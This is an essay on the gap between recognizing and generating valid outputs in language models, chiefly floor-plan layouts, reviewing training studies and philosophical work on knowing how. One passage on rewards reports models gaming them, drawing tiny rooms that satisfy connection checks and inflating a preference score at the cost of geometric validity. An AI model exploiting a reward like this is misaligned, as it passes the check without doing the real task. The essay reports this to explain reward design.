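The failures must cluster on certain outlines. Gemini solved 57.4% of the outlines within three attempts. Two more attempts solved only about a quarter of the rest, but would have solved 56% of them if every outline had been equally hard.

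The outlines probably range gradually from easy to nearly impossible for Gemini. If it could never solve 29% of them and solved the rest 47% of the time, the scores for one and five attempts would be right, but the score for three would be about 60%, which is a little too high.

Random slips could also make failures cluster, because some plans need many more numbers than others. At 99% accuracy per number, at least one of five attempts at a 200-number plan would succeed only about half the time, while at least one of five attempts at the sample plan would almost always succeed. A model that doesn't know one of the checker's hidden limits, such as the maximum of four cores, could also break it every time on a large building. But hidden limits can't be the only reason, because failures also clustered on the geometric rules alone. On those rules, Gemini's success rate rose from 42.0% with one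 attempt to 79.7% with five, but it would have reached 93% if all the plans were equally difficult.

Failures clustered even more strongly when Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to draw apartments from a list of room sizes and connections (*Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). On briefs with eight rooms, 26% of the model's first attempts had overlapping rooms. When software picked the plan with the least overlap from ten attempts, 13% of the chosen plans still had some, as did 10% when it picked from 100. If the failures had been independent and the briefs equally hard, all ten attempts would have failed on fewer than one brief in half a million. Many of these overlaps were tiny, however. Even with a single attempt, the average overlap was about 1% of the plan's area.

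Picking the best attempt requires a reliable judge, and in both studies a program did that job. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could do it without a program. The model answered ten times, then judged every item from the ten lists and kept those it accepted. The researchers had predicted this would close much of the gap, but the final lists were worse than a single attempt for three of the four model sizes. They label these results as the word-list task, but the scores fit the paper's synonym task much better.

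The 72-billion-parameter model's ten attempts together contained about half of the right words, but fewer than one in 20 of the pooled words was right. The judging step kept 90% of the right words and, by a rough calculation from the averages, about 40% of the wrong ones. Most of the words it kept were wrong because the pool contained so many wrong ones. The true result was probably somewhat better, because the dictionary that supplied the answers leaves out some real synonyms.

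Self-checking looks more promising for floor plans. If Gemini judged its own plans with the same error rates, the share of valid plans would rise from 33% to about 52%. But a model may find its own mistakes especially hard to spot, since they seemed likely enough for it to produce. Recognition scores based on other people's mistakes could therefore overstate how well a model can check its own work.

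### Writing in another order

Some language models, called masked diffusion models, start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, potentially in any order rather than from left to right. Such a model could in principle place the main walls of a building first and work out the details afterwards. But in the standard version that *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) describes, the model doesn't change a token after filling it in, so an early mistake is still permanent.

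Filling in several blanks at once also creates a new kind of error. Suppose a layout gives the position of a shared wall twice, once for each room, and a model thinks 140 and 160 are equally likely. If the model fills in both numbers in the same step, choosing each independently, they will disagree half the time. A model that writes them one after the other can copy the first. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) lists such compounding errors among the main limitations of models that fill in blanks this way, and notes that some methods blank out doubtful tokens and try again. *Learning Generation Orders for Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Variational Inference* (2026) instead trains a small helper network to choose the order in which blanks are filled. These methods are for generating sequences in general, and whether they help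 with floor plans is an open question.

Another approach keeps the usual order but delays committing to a single plan. *FloorPlan-DeepSeek (FPDS)* (2025) describes a model that writes a plan room by room and can use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial plans. The model can then drop a plan that starts badly in favor of a better one. But probable plans aren't always valid, and the paper's reported scores measure how closely the results resemble real plans, so they don't show whether beam search prevents overlaps.

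Lara and colleagues make a more useful comparison, with HouseDiffusion, a 2023 floor-plan system that adjusts the outlines of all the rooms together over many steps. On eight-room briefs, HouseDiffusion's plans needed an average of 2.5 changes to match the requested connections between rooms, while the token-by-token model's plans needed 0.15. Most of that advantage came from picking the best of ten attempts, but the model still averaged 1.89 changes with a single attempt, so writing one token at a time didn't put it at a disadvantage.

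Training made that model much less likely to produce plans with overlaps, though it still wrote each plan in a single pass. Before any training on floor plans, with three examples in the prompt, 51% of its eight-room plans had overlaps, even when software picked the best of ten attempts. The figure fell to 37% after training on real plans and to 13% after further training with a checker.

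## What models learn from text and what they learn from layouts

The model that Lara and colleagues trained got better at floor plans through practice, so perhaps general-purpose models lack that practice. Their training data contains an enormous amount of writing about design, but probably few designs in an exact form that they could learn to reproduce. Writing about corridors can teach a model what a corridor is for and help it notice a bad one, but the model may need to train on layouts to learn to draw one that fits.

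Small models trained on layouts support this explanation, because the best of them generates valid plans far more often than frontier models do. But its performance depends heavily on what it was trained on, and it can't describe a plan in words.

### How few exact plans there are

*FloorPlan-LLaMa* (Yin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the main public collections of floor plans. The largest, RPLAN, has 80,788 plans of homes in Asia. The others have between 800 and 5,000, apart from those that build on RPLAN. RPLAN stores its plans as pictures, which Lara and colleagues had to convert into coordinates before a language model could learn from them.

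Files in the construction industry's standard exchange format also store designs as text, but they are hard to learn from. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues explain that the position of a single point can depend on hundreds of references spread over thousands of lines.

Not all existing plans are worth copying. Yin and colleagues collected ratings of 14,000 plans from RPLAN and 10,000 generated by various models, and concluded that many in both groups were unreasonable. A model that imitated RPLAN perfectly would therefore reproduce its faults.

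This evidence makes it likely that frontier models have seen few layouts but doesn't prove it, because their developers rarely disclose the training data.

### Recognizing a fact before producing it

If a shortage of examples causes the gap, a model trained on few examples should recognize good answers before it can produce them. Davidson and colleagues tested this with 150 invented facts, so that they could control exactly how often each one appeared in training. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained the models only on ten differently worded sentences per fact.

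After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models what cures the disease and had them judge right and wrong answers. To catch models that tend to agree with whatever they read, the researchers asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. A model might also have learned to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for anything, so they asked whether it cures malaria. Accuracy on such control questions stayed close to its starting level.

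The study used eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two sizes each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families. All of them learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could judge answers with accuracy well above chance while almost never producing the right one. More training usually closed this gap, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end.

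Developers usually track training progress by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers wouldn't notice the gap by watching the loss.

Models learn to recognize a correct answer before they can produce it, probably because judging an answer takes less knowledge. A vague association between Hoibalbali and the disease may be enough to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one, but to produce the name, the model has to make it more probable than every other name. Davidson and colleagues point to a similar result in statistics, where it is generally easier to learn the boundary between two classes than to learn everything about how their members vary. Their experiments show that recognition comes first but don't test why.

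Recognition also lasted longer. The researchers took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from a Wikipedia-based collection. The models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined gradually and then levelled off. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. A gap between recognition and production can therefore mean that a model trained too little on the material, or that it trained enough and then trained on other things.

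### Thin coverage in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what frontier models were trained on, so they compared topics that get different amounts of coverage. Stock-index prices get a lot, basketball scores get less and lottery numbers get very little. They asked about 2002 to 2024, assuming that there is more text online about recent events.

The results followed the same order as the training experiments. The models could neither produce nor recognize the answer for old or obscure events. They could recognize it for events with somewhat more coverage, and do both for events with plenty, although they could not do both for any year's lottery numbers. This could explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on a common set of factual questions, since models may have seen those facts often enough to produce them too.

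The evidence is weaker than in the training experiments, because nobody measured the coverage and recent events may differ in other ways. The averages also need care. The paper reports that the gap is wider in smaller models, but it calculates this without allowing for guessing. The last column of this table rescales recognition so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1:

| Model | Generation | Recognition | Recognition, allowing for guessing |
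|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

After this correction, no model has much of a gap on average. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap in the paper's figures, 0.39, but its judgments were less accurate than chance. The case for a gap in frontier models therefore rests on subjects with moderate coverage, such as basketball games from around 2013.

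More reasoning didn't help the models produce these facts. GPT-5.4's generation score was 0.45 with both low and medium reasoning effort. Reasoning almost closed the gap on the word lists in Chen and colleagues' study, but that was a different kind of task. A model can work out whether a word has a double letter, but not what last year's lottery numbers were. Working out the position of a wall is more like checking for a double letter, so a lack of stored examples should matter less for a model that has time to calculate.

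### From facts to layouts

The findings apply most directly to design norms, because norms such as the usual width of a corridor are facts. A model that has rarely read a rule may accept a plan that follows it but not recall the rule when drawing. But failure to recall a rule can't explain why general-purpose models left gaps and overlaps in the Autodesk test, since the prompt prohibited both.

Drawing a layout is a skill, because a model given a new outline has no stored plan to recall. Skills may develop in the same order as facts, but this is conjecture. It seems plausible that a model needs less experience to recognize a hole in a floor than to fill every floor without leaving one, but experiments with single facts can't show that. Those experiments also presented the facts in short, clear sentences, late in the training of fairly small models.

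In the experiments, models learned both to recognize and to produce a fact from the same ten sentences, but in design the two abilities may need different material. Essays and captioned photographs might be enough to teach a model to recognize a cramped flat, but more of them might never teach it to make coordinates match. In that case, the kind of training data would matter as much as the amount.

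### Notations for learning layouts

The most detailed evidence about training on layouts comes from FLOORA, the small model in the Autodesk test. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and replaced its ordinary vocabulary with one for floor plans.

There are many ways to write the same plan in their notation. The 40 by 20 m sample plan has six spaces, which could come in 720 different orders, and each polygon could start at any of its four corners. That makes

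$$6! \times 4^6 = 720 \times 4{,}096 \approx 2.9 \text{ million}$$

texts for one plan, before counting the places on the grid where the building could stand. A model that saw all these versions would waste effort learning differences that mean nothing.

The team therefore put every plan into one standard form. They moved the building to the corner of the grid, started each polygon at the vertex nearest that corner and sorted the spaces by label. In their examples, cores come first, then corridors, then living units, so the model places the stairs and corridors before dividing up the rest of the floor. An architect might well choose that order, but here it seems to result only from alphabetical sorting. The sample plan in the prompt for general-purpose models started with a dwelling instead.

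The new vocabulary has 1,367 tokens for the notation's keywords, punctuation and numbers. Using one token per coordinate instead of one per digit raised the fully trained model's pass@5 on real outlines from 86.8% to 94.0%. The gain was 6.5 points when the team left architects' preferences out of the final stage of training. On synthetic outlines, where both versions almost always passed within five attempts, the digit version scored less than a point higher.

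When each coordinate has its own token, a model has to learn that 158 and 159 are close, which their digits would otherwise show. But it can copy the position of a shared wall in one step instead of three. The results suggest that easier copying and shorter texts helped more than a head start in relating numbers would have. The change also cut the computing time for the first stage of training by about two thirds.

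The notation still allows rooms to overlap. The team has another version that names each wall once and describes rooms as loops of walls, so a wall shared by two rooms has only one position. They used this version to check plans but trained the model on the simpler list of polygons, and relied on that training to teach it that walls must match.

*Tokenization Allows Multimodal Large Language Models to Understand, Generate and Edit Architectural Floor Plans* (Qin, Weber and Lu, 2026) describes HouseMind, a model that avoids coordinates altogether. One neural network compresses the picture of a room into a few codes from a fixed list, and another redraws the room from those codes. The codes also depend on the outline of the home, so they reflect where the room sits in it. HouseMind writes a plan as the codes for the outline, followed by a label and codes for each room.

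FloorPlan-LLaMa, Yin and colleagues' model, also uses codes, but each one stands for a patch of the whole picture and can include parts of several rooms. When Qin and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, its plans scored 0.574 for matching the connections between rooms in the real plans, compared with 0.880 for HouseMind's. That fits the idea that codes should stand for things a designer would move, such as rooms. But the original source code wasn't available and the two models differ in other ways, so the codes may not account for the whole difference.

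### Practice, correction and reward

The Autodesk team trained FLOORA in three stages and tested it after each one:

| After training on | Real outlines: pass@1 | Real outlines: pass@5 | Synthetic outlines: pass@1 | Synthetic outlines: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic plans | 23.8% | 38.1% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| Architects' corrections | 37.4% | 73.9% | 48.7% | 88.5% |
| Rewards | 79.3% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 98.3% |

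The final figures are averages over several training runs. The 78.1% and 93.5% in the comparison with general-purpose models came from one run, so they differ slightly from the final figures.

The first stage used 4.1 million synthetic plans. Most came from TileGPT's layouts, and the team stretched or shrank nearly all of these by up to 40% in each direction to get rid of the standard tile sizes. They then rotated every training plan by 20 different angles, for a total of 82 million. During training, the model had to either draw a whole plan or finish one that already had a few spaces in it.

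At this stage, a larger version of the model, with 1.7 billion parameters, passed on 24.9% of real outlines at the first attempt, only about a percentage point more than the smaller one. The model seems to have lacked suitable examples rather than capacity.

For the second stage, architects ranked four of the model's plans for each outline and corrected the best one by moving, adding or deleting walls and changing labels. This produced about one usable correction for every 400 synthetic plans. Training on the corrections raised the first-attempt pass rate on real outlines to 37.4%, but almost halved it on synthetic outlines. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues attributed the drop to differences between the architects' plans and the synthetic ones.

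The corrections let the model fill many outlines it had failed to fill before, though not reliably. Before them, it filled only 38% of real outlines within five attempts, compared with the 74% expected if failures were random and all outlines equally hard. After them, it filled 74%, compared with an expected 90%.

Rewards made it much more reliable. Both this team and Lara and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the model draws several plans for the same brief and a program scores each one. The score $R_i$ of plan $i$ becomes an advantage:

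$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score for that brief, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes plans with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every plan gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that brief. A model that never succeeds and gets no credit for near misses therefore can't learn this way, which is one reason to train on finished plans first.

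FLOORA's reward combined the checks with the architects' taste:

$$R = \tanh\left(\frac{R_{\text{pref}}}{3}\right) + R_{\text{geom}} + R_{\text{func}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The geometric and functional scores range from 0 to 1, and the last term penalizes excessive length. $R_{\text{pref}}$ comes from a preference model trained on about 90,600 pairs of plans that architects had ranked. The model scores each plan, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that architects would prefer one plan to the other. If one plan scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88%.

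The tanh function keeps the preference term between −1 and 1. Without it, the preference score rose to about 29 while the geometric score fell to 0.38, compared with 0.85 in the final version. The model could gain far more by raising the preference score than by fixing an overlap.

Most of the improvement in plan validity came from the checks. With the checks alone, the first-attempt pass rate on real outlines rose from 37.4% to 74.7%, and adding preferences raised it to 79.3%. Across the four models trained this way, the extra gain from preferences ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. Preferences are meant to improve quality rather than validity, and their effect on quality depended on model size. For the smallest model, Gemini, as the judge, favoured the plans of the version trained without preferences, but it increasingly favoured the versions trained with them as the models got larger.

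Yin and colleagues also used architects' ratings as a reward. FloorPlan-LLaMa's average score for how well the rooms function rose from 6.27 to 7.18, while its plans became slightly less similar to the real ones. That may not be a drawback, since many of the real plans were poor. But the scores appear to come from the same model that supplied the reward, so they are weak evidence that architects would see an improvement.

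Lara and colleagues based the reward only on checks. A plan with any overlap got no reward, and the others earned points for connecting the right rooms and for having the right total area. An earlier version rewarded only the connections, and the model learned to draw tiny rooms that connected correctly. Adding area to the reward stopped this. But the final reward still doesn't cover features such as daylight and escape routes, so it doesn't train the model to provide them.

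The prompt already made avoiding overlaps between rooms the top priority. So when rewards reduced the share of plans with overlaps, the model was getting better at following a rule it had been given.

### Drawing without words

FLOORA can draw plans, but the only words in its vocabulary are the notation's keywords, so it can't say what a corridor is for, state a rule, explain a choice or answer a question about a plan. A frontier model can do all of these things, but it draws valid plans much less often. A model therefore doesn't need to be able to describe good design to produce valid layouts, at least for one type of building.

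Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues don't test whether the FLOORA model that draws plans can also tell valid plans from invalid ones, so its generation-recognition gap can't be calculated. The preference model is a copy of the same network, with an output layer that gives a score instead of the next token. The network could therefore learn to compare plans, but it needed tens of thousands of architects' rankings to do so.

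A model trained on layouts can still work from ordinary language. The model that Lara and colleagues trained took its briefs as structured data, but it also worked when they wrote the same briefs in plain English. The share of eight-room plans with overlaps rose only from 13% to 14%, although mistakes in connecting the rooms rose from 0.15 to 0.37 per plan.

HouseMind goes further. It starts from the same Qwen3-0.6B as FLOORA but adds its room codes to the existing vocabulary, so it can read and write a mixture of words and rooms. Qin and colleagues trained separate versions to describe, draw and edit plans, and one version to do all three. These are some of their scores, where 1 is perfect:

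| Task | Trained for this task | Trained for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Describing: which rooms are next to each other | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| Describing: where rooms lie relative to each other | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Drawing: connections between rooms | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Editing: connections between rooms | 0.934 | 0.908 |

On this measure, the version trained for all three tasks, including describing plans, drew them no better than the version trained only to draw. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that more practice at describing would close the gap. It isn't perfect, though, because an earlier stage of training paired plans with written descriptions, and the drawing version may already have learned from those.

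The combined model also did better at describing which rooms adjoin than at drawing the right connections, even though it was trained for both. The two scores aren't comparable, because a description of a given plan is either right or wrong, while a drawing can differ from the real plan and still be good. The difference may therefore not reflect a gap between recognition and generation.

HouseMind's descriptions are also limited to what is in a plan, such as the area and position of each room. The study doesn't test whether HouseMind can explain why a plan is good or name a rule that a bad one breaks. It does compare HouseMind with general-purpose models that read images. The best of these scored 0.597 at identifying which rooms adjoin, but none had been trained on this collection of plans.

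### How far the skill extends

These models may have mastered only one narrow kind of plan. The difference between FLOORA's scores on synthetic and real outlines after its first stage supports this, because a model that had learned to divide any floor into rooms would do well on both. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues caution that FLOORA's 90% score on synthetic outlines isn't independent evidence of skill, because they had selected the training plans with the same kind of checks used to score the model.

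Results from the later stages partly answer the objection. The final model passed on 79% of the real outlines at the first attempt, though none of them had appeared in training. The gain also didn't come only from training the model to pass the checks. Human evaluators who had not helped to train the model gave its plans 89.3% of their votes, although half of the outlines they saw were synthetic.

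Lara and colleagues tested a different kind of extension. For each test, they removed every plan with a certain number of rooms from the training data, then asked the model for plans with that number. These are the percentages of plans with overlaps, after software chose the best of ten attempts:

| Rooms | Examples in the prompt only | Trained on real plans | Trained on real plans and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
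| 5 | 55 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 | 5 |
| 7 | 50 | 23 | 9 |
| 8 | 51 | 37 | 13 |

Training helped with every number of rooms, so the model hadn't just memorized plans of a particular size. It did best on five-room plans after training only on larger ones, and worst on eight-room plans after training only on smaller ones. It seems to have learned something general about keeping rooms apart, but to apply it less reliably as plans grow. The test didn't include other styles of housing, since all the plans came from RPLAN, and it couldn't measure uncovered floor, since the briefs gave no outline to fill.

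The objection still holds for the range of tasks. FLOORA draws one floor of an apartment building from three kinds of space, and it can't take requests for a nursery on the ground floor or larger flats on the sunny side. An architect who had only designed apartments could at least attempt a school, and so could a frontier model. A frontier model's general ability helps even with apartments, since Gemini managed a third of the real outlines without practice.

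The success of training also doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the gap. Whatever caused the mistakes, training could reduce them by giving a model routines that replace a search or by making it more careful with repeated numbers. A better test would apply Davidson and colleagues' method to layouts, training a model on a growing number of plans and checking at each step whether it could recognize valid plans and whether it could draw them. If recognition came first and drawing caught up, there would be much stronger support for lack of practice as the cause. FLOORA's developers came closest to this test when they trained it on between 1,500 and 9,000 of the architects' corrections. Its drawing generally improved as the number grew, but they didn't test its recognition.

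## Whether a model that states a concept has grasped it

A model may be able to state a rule without understanding it. For example, it could define an overlap correctly and still have no stable idea of what counts as one, in which case its definitions, judgements and drawings would contradict each other. The explanations so far assume that the model does understand the rule, and that something else, such as the size of the search or a lack of practice, stops the model from following it.

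The best-known study of whether models grasp the concepts they state found that they often can't use concepts they have just defined. But the models were overall no better at judging examples than at producing them, so the study is better evidence of a gap between describing a concept and using it than of one between recognition and generation. Its method is also poorly suited to floor plans, because many people can state the rules of planning but can't draw a good plan.

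### A correct definition and a failed rhyme

In the opening example of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o chose "soft". When it was asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

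They call such a failure a potemkin, after the villages that were only facades. In another of their examples, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But it gave a wrong answer when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

The rhyme example looks just like the gap in floor plans, since GPT-4o described the rule correctly, broke it and apparently recognized that it had. But one example can't show how common the pattern is.

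### Interpretations and keystones

Mancoridis and colleagues start from human exams. An exam can cover only a tiny part of a subject, but we trust it because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake.

To make this precise, they take the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ that only someone with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

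$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every question in a keystone right but its interpretation still differs from $f^*$. Suppose people only misunderstand haiku by getting the syllable count wrong. Asking for the count is then a keystone for people. But a model might give the right count and still accept any short poem about nature as a haiku, a mistake that no person makes. Its correct answer would not show whether it understood haiku.

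This definition doesn't allow for slips. One wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, even if the cause was a miscounted syllable. People miscount too, and if their slips count as interpretations, hardly any question is a keystone for them either. The problem is worse for long answers, since one miscopied number in a floor plan would count as a failure to understand.

### What the benchmark found

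The team tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, in the team's own judgement. For each concept that a model defined correctly, it then had to do three things:

- judge whether an example fitted the concept
- generate an example that met extra conditions, such as a text about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity"
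- edit an example so that it did or didn't fit, for instance by completing a haiku

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers. For judging, where a coin toss would be right half the time, the team doubled that share, so a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The rows for the three subjects are averages of the seven models' rates:

| Concepts | Judging | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
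| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall, as published | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The version in the conference proceedings gives an overall rate of 0.44 for judging, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55. The overall rate for editing is close to the rate for game theory because four fifths of the edited examples came from game theory.

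These models clearly had trouble using concepts they could define, but they were no better at judging than at generating. Doubling the error rate for judging to allow for guessing gives 0.55, so the models score 0.45 for recognition and 0.60 for generation, a gap of −0.15. Without that adjustment, judging looks easier, with about 27% wrong answers against 40% for generating.

The subjects differ so much that the average means little. In game theory, recognition was ahead of generation by 0.29, and six of the seven models did worse at generating than at judging. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 82% of the examples correctly but failed all nine of its generation tasks. For psychological biases, generation was ahead by 0.53.

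Much of this difference probably comes from what the models had to produce. A typical game-theory task was to write a 3 by 3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse). Changing one number to satisfy one condition can break another, as moving a wall can in a floor plan. For psychological biases, the models could invent a clear-cut example, but the posts they had to judge were real ones from Reddit, which may have been harder. The right answer for each post was the majority view of three psychologists.

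The part of the benchmark that most resembles floor plans shows the ordinary gap between generation and recognition. That part has only one generated answer per model for each of nine concepts. A model with a coherent concept could also show this gap, because finding numbers that satisfy several conditions at once is harder than checking whether given numbers do.

### Whether models agree with themselves

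The team tested whether the models' concepts were wrong but consistent, or inconsistent. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of each concept, then judged their own examples in a separate conversation. The incoherence score is the share of examples on which a model's judgment conflicts with what it had intended the example to be, again doubled.

The average score was 0.22, which means models contradicted themselves on about 11% of their examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored 0.03. On game theory, Claude's score was 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

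Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same idea, which is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude. But the other seven models contradicted themselves on at most 10% of their own examples. Five of those seven were also tested on the main benchmark, where 24% to 33% of their judgements were wrong. Such contradictions therefore seem too rare to explain most of their failures, although a model's own examples are probably easier to judge than other people's. We also can't tell from a contradiction whether the example or the judgement was wrong.

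A further test used no human graders. Models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and then graded their answers. They also graded altered versions of the answers, in which they had tried to insert an error. The published potemkin rate, 0.62, corresponds to unexpected grades on 31% of the answers. The paper calls this rate a lower bound, arguing that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. That argument doesn't cover the altered answers, because a model that accepts one may be right if the alteration introduced no real error.

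### Criticism, and a test on newer models

The main criticism of the study is that it has no human baseline. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorize definitions without being able to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't test people on the same tasks.

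The post also objects that doubling the error rates inflates them. Doubling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but it makes the columns easy to misread. The post itself halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models and different material. It used 400 public puzzles from ARC, a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The usual task is to apply the rule to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a program, judge five new pairs, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from the second grid to the first.

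These are the results for three of those tasks, as percentages. The third column counts each judgement separately and rescales the result so that rejecting every pair, which would be right about 71% of the time, scores 0:

| Model | Writes a correct program | Judges all five pairs correctly | Judges single pairs, allowing for guessing | Invents a valid pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 85 | 77.2 |
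| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 75 | 78.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 61 | 71.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 27 | 64.6 |

Four of the five models were better at inventing pairs than at judging them, even when each judgement counted separately. But inventing a pair is easier than meeting a design brief, because the model chooses both grids, while an architect can't choose a simpler building outline. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often chose the simplest pair they could.

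The models may also have been trained on the public puzzles, so the team wrote 50 new ones. On these, the models accepted 47% to 71% of people's wrong answers, a far higher share than for most errors introduced by software. A judge of floor plans would mostly see plausible mistakes like the ones people made. However, some of the "wrong" answers may have been defensible, because a puzzle's few examples can fit more than one rule.

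On the public puzzles, models that had written a correct program still misjudged about 7% of single pairs and failed to invent a valid pair 16% of the time. This gap between stating a rule and using it looks much smaller than in the 2025 study. Beger and colleagues see a potemkin-like failure in another finding, that when a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong, the program usually contradicted the wrong answer. That is close to inevitable, because a correct program disagrees with any answer that breaks the rule, so the failure rates are more informative.

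Reasoning narrows the gap between recognition and generation further. Without its reasoning budget, Claude's score fell by 20.9 points for inventing pairs and 22.7 for repairing them, but by only 9.5 for judging them. A model with an incoherent concept might lose about as much on every task. The larger losses on inventing and repairing fit better with the difficulty of writing an answer in a single pass.

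A model can also fail to use a concept for more ordinary reasons, such as missing knowledge. *KLEAR* (2026) sorted models' mistakes on Korean benchmark questions into missing knowledge and failures to apply it. Failures of application rose from 21.1% of wrong answers on simple recall questions to 44.0% on the questions that required the most application, but missing knowledge was still about as common on those questions.

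### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim. The poor player can recite them all from memory but still plays badly. He might not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or might not see that it applies or how to apply it. Ryle concludes that knowing how to play can't consist of knowing a set of truths about chess.

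One of his arguments is that learning more truths doesn't give someone the ability to use them. Suppose a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see it, and the teacher could go on adding statements forever. At some point, the pupil has to make the inference himself. Similarly, adding "make sure that shared walls match" to a prompt gives a model another rule to follow, and it may follow that rule no better than the first.

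Ryle counts spotting and correcting bad arguments as knowing how, along with making good ones, and he treats judging as an activity that people can do well or badly. His distinction therefore doesn't separate recognition from generation, and by his standard a model that picks the better of two floor plans shows some skill. He separates both from reciting the rules, which is also where the 2025 study found the clearest break.

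Other philosophers think that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates a problem with this view using a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a truth about how to swim but still can't swim. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defend the view, reply that knowing how to swim means knowing that truth in a practical way, which pointing at a swimmer can't provide. Critics find the idea of a practical way of knowing obscure, and some suspect that it is just knowing how under another name.

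Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program. A program breaks a task into steps that the system running it can carry out. On her account, someone who knows how to swim similarly breaks the task into movements they can make.

This version of the objection fits language models well. The models that could write a rule as a program but couldn't list the words that fit it had broken the task into steps that a Python interpreter could run. On Pavese's account, they would know how to find the words only if they could carry out those steps themselves, which they sometimes can when they reason before answering. Both sides accept that someone can have a correct sentence about a task and still be unable to do it, so the practical lesson is similar whichever side is right.

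According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, much of this recent debate misreads Ryle, so refuting the view his critics attack may not refute the one he held.

Several researchers have applied his distinction to language models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on markets in which sellers compete over location. On one group of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini did both 25.9% of the time in one set of conditions, which closed the gap, though the success rate was still low.

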